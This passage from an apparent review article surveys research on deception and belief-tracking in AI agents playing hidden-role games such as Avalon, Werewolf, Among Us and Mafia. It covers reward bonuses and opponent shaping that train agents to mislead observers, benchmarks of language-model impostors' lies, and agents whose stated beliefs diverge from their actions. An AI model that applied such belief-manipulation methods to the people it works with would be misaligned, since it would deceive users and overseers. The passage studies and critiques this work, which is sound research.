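The red player does the same thing in the first two rows, and only the observer's view of the situation differs. A bonus that penalised every shot at the general would not reflect this difference. Red also gains nothing from an observer who is already certain, because ρ is then 1 whatever red does. If each estimate builds on the previous one, the undiscounted bonuses over a game add up to the log of the ratio of starting to final suspicion, so looking green for a while earns nothing overall if red later gives itself away completely to the same observer.

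The estimates come from a network called the deception module. During training, it predicts the other players' roles and actions, and what each of them is predicting about the module's own player. Aitchison and colleagues call these last predictions inverse predictions. They trained them to match the other agents' actual predictions, so the target was what a blue player's network estimated about red, even if that estimate was wrong. Inverse predictions are therefore attributed beliefs in the full sense. To avoid reconstructing everything another soldier might have seen, the module directly predicts how that soldier would expect a red, green or blue player to act at that moment.

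### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues trained eight sets of agents, four with the bonus for red and four without it. In early tests, the bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward. At the end of training, blue players gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 if they had trained against deceptive opponents and 0.707 if they had not. A blue player who ignored the game and used only the number of players in each role would have averaged 0.659.

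Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive opponents left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. The estimates are consistent with this, but their 95% confidence intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap, and both include 0.659.

With the bonus, the red player's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Red gets 10 points for killing the general, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him. The scores imply that red prevented the rescue in 14% to 19% of games with the bonus, depending on how many of these ended because time ran out, compared with 6% to 9% without it. This is a real improvement, though red still lost most games and the gain appeared only at the end of training. Blue learned more slowly against the deceptive red player but reached the same result.

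Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. The green player learned to hide its role although it never received a bonus, and by the same measure its actions became more misleading as training went on. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was imitating green and so made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If they are right, green learned to mislead observers from an ordinary reward that no belief model contributed to.

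After training, the researchers discard the deception module, which predicted blue's suspicion. A separate policy module then plays the game using only what its soldier has observed. It may have kept only habits that the bonus rewarded, such as heading for the trees whenever a soldier is within five tiles, which is as far as blue can see. Such a habit would look like tracking blue's beliefs, but it would fail if blue could suddenly see further.

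The policy module could also contain more than habits. During training it had to predict its future bonuses as well as choose actions, and it used the same internal layers for both. An estimate of blue's suspicion would have helped it predict bonuses, although cues such as the distance to the nearest soldier might have been enough. Aitchison and colleagues verified that the red player remembered the teams of soldiers it had seen earlier, which is memory for a belief about the game's state. They report no similar check for blue's suspicion.

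### Letting the task decide what others should believe

Bayesian belief manipulation gives a fixed bonus for concealment, even when a player would do better to be recognised. A Spy in Avalon, for example, may want to mislead the Resistance while making its role clear to the other Spy. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) drops this bonus and lets the game's reward determine whether to reveal or conceal. Opponent shaping methods train an agent to account for how its actions change the other agents.

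Their method tracks a probability for each role that an observer might attribute to the agent, and updates all of them together:

new beliefs = softmax(log(old beliefs) + log(probability of the action under each role))

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, so this is Bayes' rule written with logarithms. This form lets the training program calculate how a small change in the policy would change an observer's beliefs several steps later. A second network, the belief critic, learns how much future reward tends to follow when observers hold particular beliefs. Training then pushes the policy towards actions that lead observers to the beliefs that tend to be followed by more reward.

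To calculate the update, the program must estimate what the observer thinks the agent can see. The simpler version uses the agent's own observation as the estimate. A red soldier looking at the general would then assume that every observer knows it is looking at the general, which removes the distinction between the first two rows of the table above. The other version, which Sane and colleagues tested in Avalon, adds a network that predicts each observer's view separately. The win rates below, with standard errors, are for the agent trained with the shaping.

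| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| With Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| Belief shaping, own view, 1 step ahead | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| Belief shaping, own view, 3 steps ahead | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| Belief shaping, predicted views, 1 step ahead | not reported | 0.557 ± 0.048 |

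Training agents to predict each observer's view gives the clearest gain over training on game reward alone, which suggests that distinguishing what different players have seen helps during training. The opponents in these games had trained alongside the agent, and Sane and colleagues caution that the advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents.

They also report that Bayesian belief manipulation did worse than game reward alone, which they attribute to the agent becoming so cautious that observers saw through it. That explanation may be right, but the gap is only about one standard error in each game. The result also does not necessarily contradict the higher score that Aitchison and colleagues found, because their scoring gives a red player points for letting time run out, even without killing the general.

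In Sane and colleagues' method, too, the policy receives only an observation and a role. The observers' estimated beliefs guide training but are not an input when the agent chooses an action. The agent may therefore still be acting from habit, although training with a detailed belief model can produce subtler habits than training on wins and losses.

### Beliefs that decide the vote

Other designs keep the belief model running during the game. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built GRAIL, an Avalon agent that uses a language model for conversation and calculates suspicion separately. They separated the two because language models can fail at simple deductions. Suppose two of five players are Evil, and missions by Alice and Bob and by Carol and Dave both fail. Each team must have contained one Evil player, so Eve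 is innocent. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not work this out.

GRAIL plays a version with four Good and two Evil players. It represents each player's role as an unknown in a factor graph, a network of unknowns and the rules or probabilities that connect them. One rule is that exactly two players are Evil. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games uses the teams, votes and results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil. The language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of a player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if, by its estimates, every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

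Teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games on average against four kinds of Evil team, with 20 games per pairing. Teams using the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, which is about the same, but GRAIL produced less than a tenth as much text. In a study with human players, GRAIL won 67% of games.

GRAIL's votes follow from its beliefs by a fixed rule, so showing that the beliefs control the votes requires no experiment. But these are state beliefs about who is Evil. Rahimirad and colleagues had GRAIL play only as Good and left out special roles such as Merlin "to focus on detecting deception rather than producing it". An Evil player, who already knows the roles, would have to run the calculation from a Good player's position to find out whom that player suspects. GRAIL does not do this, though its graph could probably support it, since much of the evidence it uses is public.

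Designers can also prompt a language model to reason about beliefs in words. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) prompts GPT-4 to take an opponent's perspective, work out what the opponent might do, and consider how its own actions will influence the opponent later. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions MultiMind, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 for a game like Werewolf. MultiMind combines theory-of-mind reasoning (reasoning about what others think and want) with planning and with cues from more than one medium.

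A model prompted in this way may write "Blue suspects me" before it speaks. That sentence attributes a belief to Blue, but the model might have said the same thing aloud without writing it. To find out, an experimenter has to remove or change the sentence and see whether what the model says aloud changes.

### Removing the belief layer

In an ablation, the experimenter removes or scrambles one component of an agent and measures how its behaviour changes. Serrino and colleagues tested one version of DeepRole without a layer of its value network, and another that also lacked the check that rules out impossible role assignments. The complete agent played best and the version missing both played worst, so good play depended in part on getting the role probabilities right.

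Gao and colleagues carried out a much larger ablation with language models playing Werewolf. Each game had three werewolves, three villagers, a seer who can check one player each night, a witch who can save or poison someone, and a hunter who can sometimes shoot another player on dying. A program outside the language model keeps probabilities for every player's role, as seen by each of the others. After a claim, a vote or a death, it shifts the log-odds of a role by an amount equal to

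weight of the evidence × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

The designers chose these factors by hand and do not claim the result is a true Bayesian posterior. The model's prompt then includes a summary, such as a list of the main suspects, with an instruction to treat it as opinion, not fact.

The villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games without the summary and 39.0% of 200 games with it, using the same random seeds. Adding the summary turned 58 losses into wins and 21 wins into losses, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The witch also became more careful. She poisoned someone in 29 games without the summary, hitting her own side 22 times, and in 11 games with it, hitting her own side 4 times.

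The beliefs may have helped the villagers' side find the werewolves, but there are two other possible explanations. The games without the summary used a prompt written for an agent that has one, with the beliefs taken out, and this could have made the model play worse than it would with an ordinary prompt. The summary might also have helped simply by making the model pay attention to suspects, even if it named the wrong ones. Gao and colleagues propose, but did not run, two further conditions to separate these explanations, one with a prompt that never mentions beliefs and one with the beliefs shuffled.

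The villagers' side won 25.3% of games when only it had the summary, and 31.3% when only the werewolves had it. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the summary simply helps whoever receives it. The margins of error are about seven points each, so the order of the two figures may be due to chance. But 31.3% is also higher than the 20.5% the villagers' side won when nobody had a summary, and better information for the villagers cannot explain that difference. Perhaps the extra text made the werewolves play worse, since they already knew who the werewolves were.

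The agents chose the summary's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure may understate how much the beliefs mattered, because a werewolf's top suspect is usually a teammate, whom it has good reason to spare. The figure was 37% when only the villagers' side had the summary and 9% when only the werewolves did. An agent could also use the summary to rule somebody out or to speak more cautiously, without choosing the top suspect. When Gao and colleagues told the agents more firmly to follow the summary, agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and the villagers' side won 36.2% of games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within chance.

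The size of the main effect is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues repeated the condition with the summary in 100 games under a heavier computing load, and the villagers' side won only 30.0% of them, although there were no model errors. The summary most likely did raise the win rate, but the size of the increase would vary between batches of games, and this experiment cannot show why the summary helped.

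Even with perfect controls, an experiment with shuffled summaries could show only that an agent uses state beliefs. The summary gives probabilities for roles, and Gao and colleagues say that it does not deeply model what one player thinks another believes. A similar test of attributed beliefs would need a summary that lists whom each player suspects, so that the experimenter could swap, for example, Blue's suspicions with Green's. If Red then told Blue the story that suited Green, this would show that Red uses the content of the estimates.

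### What memory adds in poker

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) removed agents' memory instead of their belief model. They had language models play long sessions of Texas Hold'em, some with a memory that lasted from hand to hand and some without. They rated how far each agent reasoned about its opponents, on a scale starting at 0. Agents with memory reached levels 3 to 5, which run from predicting opponents to reasoning about what opponents think in turn. Agents without memory stayed at level 0 in every repetition, and only agents with memory based deception on a model of the opponent.

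The agents with memory also followed a standard style of play less often than the other agents did, 67% of the time compared with 79%. Lin and Hou treat this style as close to optimal, and they interpret the difference as an attempt to exploit particular opponents.

The contrast shows, unsurprisingly, that memory was necessary for what Lin and Hou measured, since an agent that forgets every hand cannot learn that one opponent folds to large bets. But memory can hold either a record of behaviour, such as "folds to large bets", which is like the count of folds in Kuhn poker, or a belief attributed to the opponent, such as "thinks I only bet with strong cards". Removing memory removes both, so it cannot show which of them led to the bluff.

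Editing the memory would be more informative than erasing it. *Poker Arena* (2026) provides some of the tools for this. Its agents write notes during sessions of 20 hands and keep another memory between sessions. An experimenter can let them continue with their own memory, start them with an empty one, or load one from an outside file. Loading a file would let the experimenter keep the record of an opponent's bets constant and change only the note about what that opponent thinks. If the agent bluffed more after reading that the opponent believes the agent's large bets, and less after reading the opposite, the note would be influencing its play.

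### In training, in the system, or in control

The same belief model can therefore have three different roles in an agent. Suppose Red is about to speak at the meeting, and a developer wants to change Red's estimate of Blue's suspicion from 2/3 to 1/4 to see whether Red goes back to its usual story.

If the belief model was used only to train Red, as in Bayesian belief manipulation, there may be no estimate to change during play. The developer could look for one in the policy network and try steering, which means adding a vector to the network's activations during play. This might reveal only a link between the people in the room and the changed story. The fact that somebody's beliefs affected the reward during training does not show that Red estimates them now.

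If the running system includes a belief model whose output is only advisory, as in the Werewolf experiment, the developer can easily change the number in the prompt. Red may respond to the number, ignore it, or respond only to the mention of suspicion. Sensible estimates about Blue in the log would be consistent with all three. To find out which is true, the developer has to vary the number across many otherwise identical meetings and compare Red's stories.

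If the estimate controls the action, as GRAIL's beliefs control its votes, the change will alter the story whenever it moves the estimate across the rule's threshold. Red then meets the representation standard's requirement that the estimate drive behaviour. The estimate must also be of what Blue believes, which the component's label cannot guarantee. A program could store a number called "Blue's suspicion" that rises when Blue is in the room and ignores both the camera and the blackout. Red would use that number every time it chose a story, but would make the same mistakes as the version of Red that follows the room rule.

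## Asking agents what other players believe

If a language model plays Red, an experimenter can pause the game and ask the model how strongly Blue suspects it. Asking an agent during play to state its own beliefs or those of others, usually as probabilities, is called belief elicitation. The method works on any agent that can answer in words, whether or not its designers gave it a belief model.

### Questioning a copy

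Everything in a language model's conversation can affect what it does next, so asking a player a question could change the game. Experimenters avoid this by questioning a copy of the player. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a program that does this in seven-player games of Mafia. The program pauses play after each public statement. For each living player, it builds a separate request from that player's instructions, the conversation as that player has seen it, and a question with a fixed answer format. It saves the answers in its own log, and play resumes from the original conversation, which contains neither the questions nor the answers.

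The researchers searched 113,794 saved messages for traces of the questions and found none. They also ran 120 games with the questions and 120 without. The Mafia side won 84 of the games with questions and 89 of those without. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the results are also consistent with an effect of up to about 15 percentage points.

### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose Green believes with probability p that Red is the impostor, and reports the probability q. The Brier score is the squared distance between q and the outcome, which is 1 if Red is guilty and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Green's expected score is

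p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected score's slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, because exaggerating or hedging can't improve the expected score. The log score, −ln(the probability given to what turned out to be true), is also proper.

In the running example, Red is guilty. Green's probability of 1/4 gets a Brier score of 0.56 and a log score of 1.39, while Blue's 2/3 gets 0.11 and 0.41. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A player who gives Red a probability of 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.61. At a probability of 0.0001, the Brier score would hardly change, but the log score would double to 9.21.

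Proper scoring rules give a language model no incentive to be honest if it isn't rewarded for its score, but they still keep researchers from ranking an agent highly just because it states extreme numbers. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) uses them for a similar reason. It compares a model's predictions about a game with the whole distribution of outcomes instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

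### The true role and the reported belief

These scores all compare a player's own belief with the true role, so they test state beliefs. To test an attributed belief, the experimenter asks Red what Blue would say about Red, then compares the answer with what a copy of Blue actually says at the same moment. If Blue wrongly trusts Red, the correct answer is that Blue trusts Red. Studies often label both kinds of score "theory of mind".

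Even a good score at predicting other players' beliefs needs to be compared with simple baselines, and three are worth trying. The first uses base rates, such as the number of impostors divided by the number of suspects. Aitchison and colleagues' blue players, trained against deceptive opponents, did not outperform a baseline of this sort. The second assumes that everyone else shares the agent's own belief. The third uses only public events, such as accusations and votes, and predicts the suspicion that usually follows them.

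Suppose an experimenter asks Red, before anyone has spoken, how likely Blue and Green each think it is that Red is guilty. Copies of Blue and Green report 0.67 and 0.25. The answers in the last row are invented.

| How Red arrives at its answers | Answer for Blue | Answer for Green | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects its own knowledge that it is guilty | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Uses the head count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
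| Estimates what each of them saw | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

A predictor given only public cues would match the head count here, because nothing public has happened yet. Once Blue accuses Red at the meeting, the predictor would raise its estimate for both players, and Red would find it much harder to beat. Projection can also be hard to beat. White saw nothing, so it would predict Green's 1/4 exactly by reporting its own suspicion. Experiments are therefore most informative when two players have seen different things and have not yet talked about them.

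Even if Red beat all three predictors, the sceptic from the camera example could suggest that Red uses a rule linking its private cues, such as the sight of Blue in the doorway, directly to the number 2/3. Adding those cues to the third predictor would make the comparison stricter.

### Eight metrics for Among Us

The largest study of this kind is AmongUs-X, a benchmark that Mirakhor (2026) presents in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*. In it, 21 language models from seven families played 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us, each with five to seven players and one or two impostors. A single model played every role in 1,920 of the games, and in the rest one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors.

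The program prompts the living players twice in each meeting, before anyone speaks and just before the vote. Each player gives the probability that each other player is an impostor and how likely it is to vote for each candidate. For the 11 models that expose next-word probabilities, the program also uses the prompt "Is this player the impostor?" and records the probability that the next word is yes or no. Mirakhor calculates eight metrics from the answers and the game's records.

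| Metric | How it works | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Mean squared gap between stated probabilities and true roles, often shown as 1 minus the gap | A player's state beliefs |
| Deceptive efficacy | Average fall in crewmates' stated suspicion of an impostor during a meeting | Change in the crewmates' state beliefs |
| Social influence | Distance between the other players' average voting intentions before and after the discussion, from 0 to 1 | Change in what others intend to do |
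| Belief volatility | The same distance for one player's own suspicions | Change in that player's state beliefs |
| Intra-faction consensus | How far one side's voting intentions concentrate on a single target | Agreement within a side |
| Alibi grounding | Rooms a player both claimed and visited, as a share of all rooms it claimed or visited | Statements against the movement log |
| Zero-shot coordination | How widely teammates spread over the map, combined with how far their claimed rooms overlap | Movements and statements |
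| Objective-viability tradeoff | Harmonic mean of survival time and the share of tasks or kills completed | Progress in the game |

Mirakhor calls these theory-of-mind metrics, but none of them scores an agent's estimate of what another player believes. Deceptive efficacy comes closest, since it measures whether the crewmates' suspicion fell. However, the program measures that suspicion by asking the crewmates. The impostor never has to say what they think, and it could lower their suspicion with a lie that usually works.

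Judged by these metrics, a model's wins as an impostor are a poor guide to how well it deceives. When different models played each other, a rating based on a model's wins as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its detection accuracy and at 0.83 with consensus. The equivalent rating for impostors correlated at 0.47 with the metric that combines kills and survival, but at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy (95% interval from −0.10 to 0.42). Under two rating systems more sophisticated than this one, the correlations with deceptive efficacy were 0.19 and 0.17. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other and then swapped roles, the crewmates' side won whichever model played it.

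### Did the impostors deceive anyone?

When models played against themselves, all 21 had negative deceptive efficacy, between −0.167 and −0.005. The crewmates suspected the average impostor more after a meeting than before. Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone as this metric measures deception.

Lies can work and still get a negative score, though, because crewmates also share what they know during a meeting. In the running example, the four crewmates' average suspicion of Red before the meeting is 0.35 (2/3 for Blue and 1/4 for each of the others). If Blue describes what it saw and everyone believes it, the average rises to 0.67. If Red's story instead keeps the other three at 0.45, the average rises only to 0.50, so the lie worked, but Red's deceptive efficacy is still −0.15. To measure what the lie achieved, an experimenter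 would have to replay the meeting with Red silent.

The benchmark also intervenes in the discussion. To stop impostors from confessing or inventing impossible stories, the program picks an alibi for them and offers three lies to choose from. It also checks players' claims about where they were against its presence logs and can insert a "lie detected" notice into a listener's prompt. These aids prevent some silly failures, but they also do part of the agent's job of choosing a lie to suit its audience, and the notices probably make lies about location less effective.

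### What a head count would score

Mirakhor describes detection as solved because crewmates won 74% of the self-play games and better detectors won more. But a crewmate facing four others, one of them an impostor, can score 0.813 on detection just by giving each a probability of 1/4. Its mean squared error is then 1/4 × (3/4)² + 3/4 × (1/4)² = 0.1875. The table compares the scores of such guesses, based on the number of players, with the average score Mirakhor reports for each self-play set-up.

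| Crewmates and impostors | Head count, everyone alive | Head count, one crewmate dead | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.871 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.883 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.776 |

With one impostor, the models did clearly better than a head count. With two, they did about as well as a head count on average, although the strongest models may have done better, and the right comparison varies with how many players are alive at each meeting. Impostors won 7% to 8% of games alone and 35% to 54% in pairs. Mirakhor attributes the increase to two impostors covering for each other, since detection fell only modestly. But that modest fall removed nearly all of the crewmates' advantage over a head count, so worse detection may explain a good part of the increase.

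The benchmark also checks calibration, meaning whether players who give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. When different models played each other, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was below 0.02 for every model, and Mirakhor takes the stated beliefs to be faithful. This figure is hard to rely on because the table lists only 2% to 6% of the judged players as impostors. A living crewmate has at most six others to judge, at least one of whom must be an impostor, so the share should be at least 17%. If the share were 2%, a player who called everybody innocent with certainty would have a gap of only 0.02. In self-play the gap was 0.11 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for the yes-or-no word probabilities, which Mirakhor attributes to smaller samples.

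### Predictions about being suspected

Karpov and colleagues ask each player which others trust or suspect it, a question that AmongUs-X leaves out. They compare the answer with what those others report about the player's role at the same step. A report counts as suspicion if it labels the player as Mafia with at least 50% confidence.

Thirty Russian-language games played by DeepSeek models produced 5,301 such pairs. Players predicted 1,105 times that somebody suspected them, but the others reported suspicion only 420 times, a ratio of 2.63. The ratio was 1.53 in a second batch of DeepSeek games and 1.62 in 74 games played by GPT-4o-mini.

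These totals do not show how often a player named the right people, but they do limit how accurate the players could have been. Even if all 420 real suspicions were among the 1,105 predicted ones, the other 685 predictions would be wrong, and the players would be right about whether someone suspected them in at most 87% of pairs. A program that always answered "nobody suspects me" would do better, at 92%. Plain accuracy is a crude measure when suspicion is rare, and the players' answers could still help identify who is likelier to suspect them.

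Part of the excess may come from the coding. In the opening round, 91.6% of the role guesses by players outside the Mafia were "unknown", which was coded as neutral, so a player who sensed a mild suspicion got no credit for it. Projection could also produce the excess. A Mafia member who assumed that others share its knowledge would think that everyone suspects it, while an innocent player making the same mistake would think that no one does. Splitting the pairs by role, which the program's logs should allow, would show whether the false alarms come from Mafia members. Karpov and colleagues do not report that split, or any comparison with projection or with a predictor given only public events.

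In the same 30 games, players' state beliefs became more accurate. The share of living Mafia members that other players correctly identified rose from 1.5% in the opening round to 62.5% in the second round of play. But players were overconfident when they stated a confidence of 80% or more, with an average confidence of 89.6% and an accuracy of 61.4%.

### How accusations move listeners

To plant a belief deliberately, a liar has to predict how a particular listener will react. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 40 open-weight model configurations, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, reacted to 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. The messages came from 200 seven-player Werewolf games, which the models read from a villager's point of view. For each message, the model rated how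 wolf-like the accuser and the accused seemed, from −3 (strongly on the village side) to +3 (strongly on the wolf side). After reading the message, it reported how much each opinion had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

Accusations made most of the models more suspicious of the accused player. An outright accusation by a villager shifted opinion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points towards the wolf side, and one by a wolf shifted it by 0.74. Prior trust had more effect than the accuser's real role.

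| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Shift against the accused, villager accusing | Shift against the accused, wolf accusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Larger models were harder to fool if they already distrusted the speaker. When a wolf they distrusted accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (+0.47). Models with up to 4 billion parameters became more suspicious of the accused and trusted the wolf more.

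These numbers describe the listeners' state beliefs, which nobody asked the accuser to predict, but they do show when tracking beliefs would help an accuser. Against small models, a wolf could follow the rule "accuse someone" and gain almost every time. Against larger models, accusing someone hurts the wolf if the listener distrusts it, so a wolf that knows who trusts it can choose better. The rule "accuse someone after others have agreed with me" might work nearly as well, since agreement is a public sign of trust.

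An experimenter could use this material to properly test attributed belief by asking the accuser, before it speaks, how far each listener's opinion will move. A good baseline would predict the average shift of about one point for every listener. To beat it, the accuser would have to predict which listeners will move more than others.

### Confidence at the moment of action

An agent may also state a belief and then act on something else. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, examined this with a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. A language model played against a simple rule-based program. In a single response each turn, the model gave its move and a probability for where the opponent's royal piece was.

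Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the main model tested, captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability above 0.5 of being royal, and only one was. Its Brier score over all its captures was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 from spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. Four other set-ups were right more often, from 2 of 14 cases to 4 of 8, but these samples are tiny. Captures are also an unrepresentative sample, because players leave ordinary pieces exposed more readily than royal ones. Joshi therefore scored the model's beliefs on every turn after the royal piece could first have changed, and they were still worse than the even spread.

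Joshi's baselines are stricter than those in the other studies. They include a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state, and even that did not reliably beat the even spread against this opponent. The model was therefore confident about something that even a better reasoner could not have worked out.

The belief tested is a state belief, about where a piece is. The opposing program did not model what the language model believed. A test of attributed beliefs would need an opponent that estimates where the language model's royal piece is, and the language model would be asked what that estimate is.

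The model made 91 captures on turns when it had also named at least two possible locations for the royal piece. It captured one of the pieces it had named only 26% of the time, about as often as it would have if its beliefs and captures had been matched at random (29%). In one game, it gave one piece a 70% chance of being royal and another a 20% chance, then captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece happened to be royal.

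### Whether asking creates the belief

Questioning a copy of the player keeps the answer from affecting the game, but it does not show that the player had an answer before the question. When a copy of Red is asked "How strongly does Blue suspect you?", it may work out for the first time who was in the room, which the Red still playing may never do.

Asking the same question repeatedly gives some indication of whether a player already held the belief it reports. Karpov and colleagues asked for the main suspect five times at each of nine saved moments and compared the answers in pairs, of which 42 of 90 disagreed. At the four moments during introductions, when players knew almost nothing, 30 of 40 pairs disagreed, as answers made up on the spot would. At the two votes and the one moment of discussion, none of the 30 pairs disagreed. These stable answers could come from a belief the player already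 held or from a copy of the player that draws the same obvious conclusion each time it is asked.

The form of the question also affects the answer. In a game that Karpov and colleagues describe, a player called Bailey ranked Gray as its top suspect but also labelled Gray a villager with 75% confidence, then voted for Gray. What Bailey seems to have believed depends on which of the two answers one reads. Some of Karpov and colleagues' set-ups also show players their earlier answers, which can make later answers more similar. Yang and colleagues deliberately did the same to isolate the effect of the accusation, and they acknowledge that this may have anchored the shifts in players' answers. Joshi raises the related problem that when a player is asked for a move and a belief together, each request may influence the other.

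An experimenter can measure the effect of asking by starting two copies of Red from the same saved point in the game. The experimenter asks one copy to estimate Blue's suspicion before it speaks at the meeting, and lets the other speak straight away. If the copies give different accounts over many pairs, asking changed what Red said, and the stated estimate is a poor guide to how Red plays when nobody asks. If they give the same accounts, Red either had already made the estimate or does not use it.

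### Beliefs that do not reach the action

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares the theory of mind of language models to saying that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors, which loses to rock. *Observer, Not Player* uses the existing terms "literal" theory of mind for predicting others and "functional" theory of mind for adapting to them. *TriEx* (2026) reports systematic mismatches between what agents say, believe and do in games with hidden information.

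A mismatch does not always mean that the agent ignored its belief. A werewolf that knows whom the villagers suspect may join them or defend the suspect, depending on its goal. Even when an agent acts in line with its stated belief, that belief may be wrong. Joshi contrasts this case with work by Pal and colleagues, who found that models' actions, such as placing bets, often contradict the confidence they state separately.

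In Karpov and colleagues' 30 games, players outside the Mafia voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 votes, or 86%. Random choice would have produced a match 24% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers are related to the votes, but random choice is a weak baseline. If everyone had been accusing one player, the accusations could have produced both the ranking and the vote. A predictor that always picked the most accused player might come close to 86%.

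An agent may also act on an estimate that it does not state. Mirakhor points out that an impostor may keep up its cover story even in a private answer, and hopes that the yes-or-no word probabilities are closer to what the model has concluded. But those probabilities are also answers to a question, and neither they nor the private answers need match what the network represents internally. The calibration results cover only crewmates, so they do not show how honestly impostors answered. Agents that learned a game from scratch, like those in Hidden Agenda, cannot answer in words, but this is not evidence that they form no estimates.

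The most useful test of a deceptive agent would compare its stated estimate of Blue's suspicion with the story it then tells. Over many meetings, an analyst could predict Red's choice of story from everything Red had seen, then check whether adding Red's estimate improves the prediction. An improvement would suggest that the estimate reflects something Red uses. It could also mean that the analyst had left out a cue, such as the light on the camera, that influenced both the estimate and the story.

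## False-belief tests inside games

White, who saw nothing, could predict Green's suspicion exactly by reporting its own, because the two happened to match. A false-belief test prevents such coincidences by leading another player to believe something untrue while the tested agent knows the truth. An agent that assumes the other player shares its view then gives the wrong answer.

Suppose Blue finds the body in the storage room and runs to fetch the others. While Blue is away, Red drags the body to the engine room, so Blue is now mistaken about where it is. If Red expects Blue to lead the group to the storage room, that expectation doesn't match the body's actual location, which Red knows. It most likely comes from some record of what Blue saw.

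### The Sally-Anne test and its control

Psychologists developed the best-known version of the test for children. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and a child who says "in the box" has given the toy's real location.

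A single right answer is weak evidence that a child tracks Sally's belief, because a child who always names the toy's first location would also say "in the basket". The test therefore needs a true-belief control, in which Sally watches Anne move the toy and the right answer is "in the box". The table adds a third case and compares three simple rules.

| What happens | Where Sally will look | "Where the toy is" | "Where Sally first put it" | "Where Sally last saw it" |
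|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the toy while Sally is out | basket | box (wrong) | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the toy while Sally watches | box | box | basket (wrong) | box |
| Anne moves the toy while Sally is out, and a friend tells Sally | box | box | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) |

The classic test and its control exclude the first two rules but not the last, which an agent can follow without attributing any beliefs. The third case excludes the last rule, although a sceptic could extend that rule to cover what Sally last saw or heard.

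In hidden-role games, many players have false beliefs about who is on which side. But an impostor can handle most of these beliefs by assuming that nobody knows its role. So a test inside the game has to include moments when somebody does know, and check whether the impostor then plays differently.

### Predicting the moves of a mistaken agent

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built an early machine version of the false-belief test. An agent in a small grid world gets the most reward by stepping on a star and then collecting its favourite of four objects. It sees only the five-by-five square of cells around it. One time in ten, the four objects change places as the agent reaches the star. If the agent can't see the swap, it heads for where it remembers its favourite being, and so acts on a false belief.

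A separate network, the observer, predicts what the agent will do next. It is given a full view of the grid, the current episode so far, and four earlier episodes of the same agent, which reveal the agent's preferences. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

For the Sally-Anne test, they led agents past their favourite object to a star at varying distances, and calculated how much a swap reduced the chance of turning back:

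effect of the swap = [P(turn back, no swap) − P(turn back, swap)] / P(turn back, no swap)

If a swap cut an agent's chance of turning back from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the effect would be 75%. The chance fell sharply when the object's old place was within two cells, where agents could see that the object had gone, but did not change when the swap happened out of sight. The observer predicted both patterns, even though it could see every swap.

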